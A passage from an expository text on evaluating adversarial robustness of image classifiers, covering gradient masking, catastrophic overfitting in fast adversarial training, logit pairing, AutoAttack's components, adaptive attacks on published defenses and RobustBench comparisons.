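When a transfer attack does better than a white-box attack, something is probably wrong with the white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs of masking:

1. One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative attacks.
2. Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
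5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

They concluded that PGD training does not obfuscate gradients. Their attacks fooled the network on some images but did not lower its accuracy below the published figure. Mądry and colleagues had already tested for all five signs. On the digit network, for example, white-box PGD had lowered accuracy further than FGSM or a transfer attack.

They also cautioned that other researchers had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, and that training only on L∞ changes gives limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. These reservations concern how far the method extends, and neither is evidence that the robustness measured on CIFAR-10 within the L∞ budget was false.

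Any of the five signs of masking is a reason to distrust a result, but the absence of all five does not show that the gradients are useful. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might miss some cases. Many later papers still used it as a test that a defense could pass.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, presented a counterexample called Parametric Noise Injection. It combines adversarial training with random noise in the network's weights or internal signals, which stays on when the network is in use. According to the paper that introduced the defense, it shows none of the five signs.

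On 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network without noise had 50.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Adding noise to the weights raised this to 60.6%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%. The noise had therefore reduced robustness by about six points, although the attack without averaging had shown a gain of about ten. The checklist result came from the defense's original paper, not from these ImageNet networks, so the counterexample combines results from different experiments.

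*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticizes checklists for giving mostly yes-or-no answers and proposes measures of how strongly a network masks its gradients.

### Training against a one-step attack

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained an ImageNet network on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step (*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016). With a perturbation budget of 16/255, accuracy under that attack rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. Under an iterative attack with the same budget, it rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

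A network trained on FGSM examples classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered with a budget of 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to an image carries information about that label. A network can learn to classify the image from this pattern instead of from the object. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks and with one-step attacks that did not use the correct label.

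Leaked labels may not fully explain this effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), which proposed one of the nine ICLR defenses, reports the same effect for an attack that never received the correct label. It suggests that after one-step training, a full step along the gradient can lower the loss instead of raising it.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained more generally how one-step training can go wrong. Such training minimizes

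$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big) \Big]$$

The weights θ determine both the loss on the altered image and the gradient used to choose the alteration. Training can therefore reach a low loss in two ways. It can make every allowed change harmless, or it can make the gradient lead to a harmless change while harmful ones remain. Tramèr and colleagues called the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

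A case with one pixel shows what this looks like. The attacker may change the pixel by an amount δ between −0.3 and 0.3, and the loss follows straight lines between these points:

| δ | −0.30 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

At the original image, the loss rises slightly to the right, so FGSM moves to 0.30, where the loss is only 0.10. The harmful change is to the left. An attacker who first moves 0.15 left or right at random and then computes the gradient has a 50% chance of reaching it.

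Tramèr and colleagues tried this kind of attack on the network from the 2016 ImageNet study. The attack uses half the budget for a random step and the other half for a gradient step, so it still needs only one gradient.

| Attack, with a budget of 16/256 | Error rate, ordinary network | Error rate, one-step-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
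| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| One gradient step, transferred from another ordinary network | 43.8% | 36.3% |

On the one-step-trained network, starting an attack with a random step worked better than starting with a gradient step, so the gradient at the original image was misleading. The transfer attack also beat the single-step white-box attack, which is one of the five warning signs. Neither happened on the ordinary network.

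On average, the one-step-trained network had larger gradients than the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), but the loss curved so sharply near each image that the gradients pointed the wrong way. Adversarial examples made on the one-step-trained network were also weaker against other networks, so training had evidently weakened the attack itself as well as making the network resist it.

The paper's remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some training examples from other networks with fixed weights, so the network being trained cannot weaken those examples. On a larger ImageNet network, this reduced the worst error rate under transfer attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, but white-box iterative attacks still succeeded.

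The argument about degenerate minima applies to PGD as well as FGSM. If a network had weights that made PGD fail, its PGD training loss would be low too. A stronger attack makes such weights harder to reach by accident, but only tests with other attacks can show whether training has avoided them.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training is attractive because it takes little compute. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) made it work by starting FGSM from a random point within the budget and using a slightly larger step. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, tested against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

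| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 min |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

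The best one-step method came within five points of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. Two close variants had no robustness, although their clean accuracy looked normal. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images, so the network has adapted to one attack rather than memorized those images in the usual sense.

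Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed the failure as it happened. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and a budget of 8/255. For the first 20 or so epochs (passes through the training images), FGSM and PGD gave similar results, and the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss. Around epoch 23, this changed within a single epoch:

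| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Anyone who monitored training with FGSM alone would have seen robust accuracy double at the moment it vanished.

Gradient alignment compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within the budget:

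$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

Here η is a random change and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A value of 1 means that the gradient points the same way throughout the budget, so FGSM finds the worst change in one step. A value near 0 means that the gradient at the original image gives almost no information about the gradient elsewhere. Randomly initialized networks start with high alignment, which is why FGSM training works at first.

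Even a network with a single layer of four filters can collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one in which a filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. When they set that filter to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also disputed the first explanation of why random starts help. Wong and colleagues had suggested that the training examples need to cover the whole range of allowed changes, whereas plain FGSM always moves each pixel by the full budget. To test this, they modified PGD training so that it too used only full-budget changes. Accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so varying the size of the changes did not seem to matter.

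Their own explanation is that a random start makes the changes smaller. With a step of size α, the typical change per pixel is about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 - \tfrac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

For a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, this is about 7.1/255. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, so FGSM is less likely to fail. With a step of 16/255, the formula gives the full 8/255, which fits the failure of that setting in the table above. To test this directly, they removed the random start and reduced the FGSM step to 7/255. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

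If this explanation is right, random starts should only postpone the problem, and they did. In these experiments, random starts raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), random starts delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

Two other remedies address the collapse more directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse at budgets as large as 32/255 but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) used FGSM but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse began. The network lost and regained its robustness several times but ended up robust.

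Using more attack steps in training reduces the risk of collapse but does not remove it. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger budgets, while ten-step PGD training still reached 30.7% accuracy at 16/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Whether an attack is strong enough to train against therefore depends on the budget, the data and the number of steps.

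Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share, such as the wheels on cars and trucks. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. Here the change made by the training attack acts as the pattern, much as in the label-leaking explanation of 2016. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to gradual movement of the weights.

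These accounts may be compatible, since a network could lose shared features and local linearity at the same time. Researchers are still proposing remedies. *SORA* (2026) groups the existing ones by method, including added randomness and step sizes that adapt during training.

### Adversarial logit pairing

An ordinary PGD test easily exposes the collapse of one-step training. The weakness of adversarial logit pairing was harder to detect, because its designers trained and tested it with iterative attacks. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, extended adversarial training with a penalty that grows with the difference between a network's logits for a clean image and for its altered version. They hoped this would make the network represent the two images similarly.

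They tested the method on ImageNet against targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for their version of PGD training and 1.5% for the best earlier defense. Their attacks used at most 10 steps.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that its designers had released, changing only the number of PGD steps. Accuracy dropped significantly when they raised the number from the default of 20 to 100. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its chosen wrong answer 98.6% of the time. Plots showed that the loss surface around some images was bumpier than an ordinary network's, so PGD needed more steps to increase the loss.

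The designers accepted this result but said their published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures therefore come from two different networks trained with the same method.

Engstrom and colleagues also pointed out that logit pairing departed from the min-max objective in two ways. It trained partly on clean images, and its training attack aimed at a particular wrong class instead of maximizing the loss.

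Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, examined more networks and varied more of PGD's settings. They tested another released network on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and trained their own networks with logit squeezing. This method, also from Kannan et al. (2018), penalizes large logits and takes less computation, since it uses no adversarial examples.

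| Data and budget | Training | Accuracy, default PGD | Accuracy, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD training | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | Adversarial logit pairing, released network | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 16/255 | PGD training | 25.5% | 16.3% |

On Tiny ImageNet, logit pairing looked more robust than PGD training under the default attack but less robust under the strongest one. The PGD-trained networks also lost accuracy, but much less, which is good evidence that weak testing was not the main reason they looked robust. The Tiny ImageNet comparison is not entirely even, though, because the released logit-pairing network had started from one trained on the full ImageNet dataset. Its clean accuracy was 72.0%, against 41.2% for the PGD-trained network.

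When Mosbach and colleagues added logit pairing to adversarial training, the change in accuracy under their strongest attack ranged from a loss of about two points to a gain of about four, depending on the dataset and the share of clean images in training. They could not tell whether the gains came from real robustness or from a more distorted loss surface.

On Tiny ImageNet, the strongest attack doubled the default step size, took 400 steps instead of 10, and used 100 restarts. On MNIST, using larger steps and raising their number from 40 to 200 lowered the accuracy of the model trained with logit squeezing from 70.6% to 39.0%. Removing most of the remaining accuracy took 10,000 restarts, because on some images PGD could find an error only from a favorable starting point.

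## How robustness is tested with several attacks and many restarts

The digit network trained with logit squeezing had 70.6% accuracy against PGD with some settings and 5.0% with others. Researchers have developed ways to choose such settings, combine attacks, and check whether a test was strong enough.

### Steps and restarts

Two basic settings of a PGD test are the number of steps in each run and the number of random starting points. Mądry and colleagues varied both when testing their PGD-trained digit network. The third column gives the number of gradients the test computes for an image that withstands every run.

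| Steps | Starts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Adding steps strengthened the attack more per gradient than adding starts did. With one start, the extra steps took 60 more gradients per image and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, while adding 19 starts took 760 more gradients and lowered it by 2.8 points. Both changes together lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, nearly the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that longer runs and extra starts expose errors on partly different images.

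Carlini and colleagues recommend checking whether a run is long enough by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds more often. The 40-step attack in the table is too short by this standard. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and steps of one color level, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though attacking one defense required a million. They also advise using at least 10 random starts. They argue that a defender cannot justify a short test by assuming a weak attacker, because few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

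An attack can pass the doubling test and still be weak, because a plateau in the loss shows only that this particular attack has stopped improving. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, ran 1,000 steps of PGD with seven step sizes on adversarially trained networks. At every step size, the loss tended to level off early, below the values a better attack reached.

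In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) suggest that when computation is limited, testers should tune the attack with a single start, then use the remaining computation for restarts. Over a year of testing networks, they never found that the common combination of cross-entropy loss, gradient signs and a fixed step of about a tenth of the perturbation budget worked best. They usually begin with Adam, which adapts the step for each pixel, and cut the step size tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters. With careful tuning, ordinary PGD lowered the digit network's accuracy to 88.21%.

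If a network makes random choices, restarts can also make it look less robust than it is. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a randomized classifier that misclassified the same unaltered digit about 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, submitting the unaltered image 100 times produces at least one error with a probability of 99.4%. A test that counts any error in any run would record that as a successful attack. For randomized networks, Croce and Hein therefore classify each altered image five times and report the average accuracy.

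### Scoring each image by its worst attack

Different attacks often fool a network on different images. Suppose that a network classifies ten unaltered images correctly, and that a researcher runs three attacks on each of them:

| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | 60% |
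| B | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | 70% |
| C | right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | 60% |
| Worst case | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 20% |

A report that gave only the strongest single attack would put robust accuracy at 60%. But an attacker with full access to the network can run all three attacks and keep whichever altered image works, so only images 5 and 6 have withstood the test. Worst-case scoring counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly after every attack:

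$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\, \min_{a}\, c_a(x_i)$$

Here N is the number of images, and c is 1 if the network classifies image i correctly after attack a and 0 otherwise. Each restart counts as a separate attack. The combined accuracy depends on how much the sets of images that fool the network overlap, so it can't be calculated from the separate accuracies alone. If the accuracies under three attacks are 60%, 70% and 60%, the combined accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

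Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the combined figure is often close to that of the best single attack. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, for example, the best single attack in AutoAttack left 44.3% of answers correct, and all four together left 44.0%. The difference was larger on a network trained with bilateral adversarial training, a 2019 method, where the best attack left 29.1% correct and all four left 26.9%.

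Worst-case scoring also makes defenses easier to compare. If one network does better against attack A and another does better against attack B, the separate results don't show which is more robust. The combined score gives each network a single figure, and these figures can be compared if both networks face the same attacks under the same threat model.

### What the attack maximizes

A higher cross-entropy loss does not always bring an attacker closer to an error, as the comparison with BETA showed. Cross-entropy has another weakness, which concerns its gradient with respect to the image:

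$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,\nabla_x z_k \;-\; (1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is p − 1 for the correct class and p for every other class, where p is the probability the network gives that class. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, all these values are close to zero. A tiny gradient is not a problem in itself for PGD with an L∞ budget, which uses only the gradient's sign. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which rounds positive values below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. When the whole gradient becomes zero, PGD stops moving.

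A network can reach this state without becoming any more robust. Multiplying all logits by the same number greater than 1 raises the network's confidence but leaves the order of the logits unchanged, so its answer for each image, altered or not, stays the same.

Two other losses avoid the problem. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, compares the highest wrong logit with the correct one:

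$$\text{CW} = m - z_y$$

Here m is the highest logit of any wrong class. The loss is positive exactly when the network makes an error, and its gradient does not shrink as confidence rises. Its value still depends on the scale of the logits, however, so a network with extremely scaled logits could in principle mask this gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides by another difference between logits:

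$$\text{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The denominator is the highest logit minus the third-highest. The table shows these losses for the example from the first section, an image of a 3 whose second-highest logit is for the digit 8.

| Logits multiplied by | Logits of 3, 8 and the others | Probability of a digit other than 3 | CW loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, −2 | 0.13 | −2 | −0.33 |
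| 10 | 40, 20, −20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.33 |
| 100 | 400, 200, −200 | 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.33 |

In the middle row, the computer rounds the probability of the digit 3 to exactly 1. This removes the last term, which is half of the gradient, and leaves only the tiny sum over the wrong digits to guide the attack. In the last row, the probability of an error is far below what single precision can represent, so the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero. The DLR loss is the same in all three rows.

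Croce and Hein found such a network among published defenses. When they attacked it using PGD with the cross-entropy loss, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack had little effect. The same attack worked much better when they divided the logits by a constant.

Across 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness, an improved version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.5% with CW and 48.5% with DLR. CW and DLR were close on average, but on individual networks CW left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also concludes that no single loss is reliable enough. Switching from cross-entropy to CW or DLR during a run lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 points on average.

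### The parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks and scores each image by the worst result. The user sets only the norm and the budget.

| Attack | Goal | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raise the loss within the budget | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD with targeted DLR | Reach a chosen wrong class within the budget | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Find the smallest change that causes an error | 9 runs of 100 steps |
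| Square Attack | Find an error by random search, without gradients | 1 run of up to 5,000 tries |

APGD, or Auto-PGD, is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget, which carry it quickly across the allowed region, and halves them when progress slows. Each move also keeps part of the previous one, so that the attack doesn't change direction too abruptly. In a run of 100 steps, APGD reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

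1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss. At the first review, this means 16 or fewer of the 22 steps.
2. The best loss so far has not improved since the last review, and APGD did not halve the step size at that review.

After halving the step size, APGD resumes from the best point it has found. With a budget of 8/255, it starts with steps of 16/255. If it halves them at each of the first four reviews, they reach 1/255 by iteration 70. Large early steps partly replace restarts, and small later ones can reach narrow peaks in the loss that a fixed step size would jump over.

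Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without APGD's kind of momentum. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR. Where APGD did worse, it was mostly on networks with masked gradients. The best PGD version on those networks used a fixed step size of twice the budget, and steps that large probably worked as a kind of random search.

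The second attack runs APGD nine times, each time aiming at a different one of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On CIFAR-10 these are all the wrong classes. Aiming at a class t requires a small change to the DLR loss:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

With the original denominator, the loss would always equal −1 when the correct class ranks first and the target ranks third, because the numerator and denominator would differ only in sign. A constant loss has zero gradient, so the new denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits.

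Gowal and colleagues had already shown why it helps to target one wrong class at a time. Their MultiTargeted attack maximizes the same difference between logits as BETA, with a new wrong class at each restart. Their example is a linear classifier with three classes and a single input number. Raising the number brings the logit of class 1 close to that of the correct class but never above it, while lowering the number far enough makes the classifier predict class 2. PGD with the CW loss targets whichever wrong class has the higher logit at the starting point. Half of all starts therefore raise the number and fail, so the chance that at least one of two random starts succeeds is only 75%. MultiTargeted targets each wrong class in turn, so it always succeeds within two runs.

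For any linear classifier and convex set of allowed changes, MultiTargeted provably finds the best attack if it has one restart per wrong class. Gowal and colleagues tested ordinary PGD with two restarts on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an error was possible, PGD found one 96.2% of the time, but only 92.4% of the time when just one wrong class could outscore the correct one, as is usual for a good classifier.

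Deep networks offer no such guarantee, and one can construct examples where ordinary PGD does better. MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%. On their MNIST network it lowered accuracy to 88.36%, while well-tuned ordinary PGD lowered it slightly further, to 88.21%. Croce and Hein similarly found that targeted APGD was stronger than untargeted APGD on 35 of 36 networks for color images but usually weaker on MNIST.

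The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change to an input that causes an error, and AutoAttack counts a success if that change is within the budget. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as locally flat and uses the gradients of their logits to move toward it. It sometimes works where PGD fails, because it doesn't follow the gradient of a loss.

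Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it brings the network closer to an error. It needs only the network's output scores, so misleading gradients have no effect on it.

Each attack finds some adversarial examples that the others can miss. The table shows the accuracy of five networks under each attack. The first two networks come from Mądry and colleagues, and the other three use different defenses.

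| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| PGD training, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Jacobian regularization, CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
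| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient-based attacks (two versions of APGD, and FAB) gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was weaker, as expected if the gradients are informative. On the neural level-set network, whose cross-entropy gradient vanished, cross-entropy APGD barely reduced accuracy, while FAB halved it. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB found no errors, and Square Attack reduced accuracy more than either version of APGD.

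Targeted APGD was the most dependable of the attacks. On all 49 networks without random components, it was less than 12 points behind the best single attack. At worst, FAB was 59 points behind, Square Attack 70 and cross-entropy APGD 89.

Cross-entropy is still useful against randomized networks. FAB stops at or very near the boundary between two classes, where a slightly different random draw can restore the correct answer. Maximizing cross-entropy keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class after the first error, so the error is more likely to persist.

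### Attacks designed for one defense

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. The designers of a fixed set of attacks can only account for the defenses they know about. Carlini and colleagues argue that a serious evaluation must also include adaptive attacks. A researcher who proposes a defense should ask why existing attacks might fail against it and then try as hard as possible to break it.

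Their checklist, which Mądry co-wrote, includes the signs of gradient masking and several further checks:

- Test with attacks that differ from the one used in training.
- Include an attack without gradients, an attack that sees only the network's final answer, and a transfer attack from a network as similar as possible.
- On about a hundred images, try many thousands of random changes each and look for errors that the gradient attacks missed.
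- Plot accuracy against the budget until the attack always succeeds.
- Try any newly invented attack on a defense that is already known to be weak, to make sure that the attack works at all.

An attack counts as a break only if it stays within the limits under which the defense claimed to be robust. The checklist comes with a warning that passing it is neither necessary nor sufficient. A useless defense could meet every item, and PGD training does not meet all of them. Carlini and colleagues also want defenders to publish their code and trained networks. The researchers who examined the defenses from the 2018 ICLR conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

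According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defense papers that included adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether the defenses had improved as well, they tested thirteen from leading conferences. The designers of almost all of these had already tested them with adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen using only known techniques. They found that most of the defenses added no robustness.

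One of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a network, here the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. Its designers intended this to make gradients useless. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss jumps between flat stretches, and the gradient describes only the current one. They reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version that also used adversarial training. They had run gradient attacks of only 20 to 40 steps and relied on transfer attacks for their black-box test.

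Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at every step, which smooths out the jumps. After 100 steps, the network's accuracy was 0.16%. The attack computes two million gradients per image, far more than any standard test. Networks adversarially trained without the extra component keep much of their robustness under strong attacks, so adding the component had made this network less robust. The attack used in training had presumably failed for the same reason as the one used in the original test.

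Another of the thirteen defenses tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to each image and checking whether the logits change unusually. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks are easy to detect because PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong answer, while attacks that seek the smallest change stop so close to the decision boundary that noise undoes them. So they altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Every altered image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught at most 17% of them. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

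The two attacks have little in common, and no single method would have worked on all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They picked the thirteen partly to illustrate different ideas, so we can infer little from the result about the average defense, but it shows that an adaptive test by a defense's own designers is weak evidence of robustness.

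*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and adaptive attacks break them. It lists adversarial training as an exception that "remains empirically robust", though with significant limitations.

### Where AutoAttack's figure is too high

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy reported for them and lists AutoAttack's result separately. If the two figures differ, AutoAttack overestimated the network's robustness. The table gives four such entries from the CIFAR-10 ranking with an L∞ budget of about 8/255, as it stood in April 2026. The first three add a component to an adversarially trained network, and the last column gives that network's accuracy without the component.

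| Added component | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Attack that lowered it | Without the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Transfer from the original network | 66.56% |
| MeanSparse, first network | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with an approximate gradient | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, second network | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with an approximate gradient | 71.07% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts and one restart of APGD | – |

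Stable Neural ODE passes the image's features through a differential equation whose solutions settle toward stable points. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to add almost five points of robustness to the original network. But AutoAttack doesn't include a transfer attack. Adversarial examples made on the original network and transferred to the defended one lowered its accuracy to more than two points below the original network's.

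MeanSparse simplifies a trained network's internal features by removing small deviations from their average. This step gives poor gradients, so the stronger test used Athalye and colleagues' remedy for shattered gradients. Under that test, the apparent gain disappeared in both networks. The first network would rank first on AutoAttack's figures, but the lower figure from the stronger test puts it second. The 0.6-point difference from the original network is too small to show that MeanSparse does harm, because the original faced only the standard test.

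Attacking k-Winners-Take-All effectively required no new method, because AutoAttack already included Square Attack. However, a single run was too short for such an irregular loss. The 0.16% figure from Tramèr and colleagues is for a different network with the same defense.

Extra attacks have made much less difference to networks that rely on adversarial training without such components. RobustBench lists eleven entries whose designers ran MultiTargeted as well as AutoAttack. The extra attack lowered these networks' accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, or at most 13 of the 10,000 test images. MultiTargeted closely resembles AutoAttack's own targeted attack and would probably miss the same adversarial examples, which weakens this evidence. But the large errors in the table all come from components that interfere with gradients.

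### Automatic test design

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, use software to choose the attacks. It builds a set by repeatedly adding the attack that fools the most additional images per extra step. They built one set for L∞ and one for L2, each on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and applied them unchanged to 45 defenses from RobustBench. In all but one case, the measured accuracy under attack was at least as low as with existing sets of attacks, and in 29 cases it was the lowest yet reported. The method can find better combinations of known attacks, but it does not invent an attack for an unfamiliar defense.

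A newer approach measures robustness at every budget at once. Minimum-norm attacks, of which FAB is one, return the smallest harmful change they can find for each image. Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of images whose smallest known harmful change exceeds that budget. Take two networks, each tested on five images:

| Network | Smallest harmful changes found, in 255ths | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 |
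|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 9, 9, 10, 10 | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 14, 15 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, network A looks twice as robust. At either of the other budgets, B does better.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that such reversals are common. They used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defenses at ten L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Their own test automatically chooses a set of minimum-norm attacks, much as Liu and colleagues did, within a limit on the number of forward and backward passes through the network. They selected the attacks using 17 networks and tried them on 13 others.

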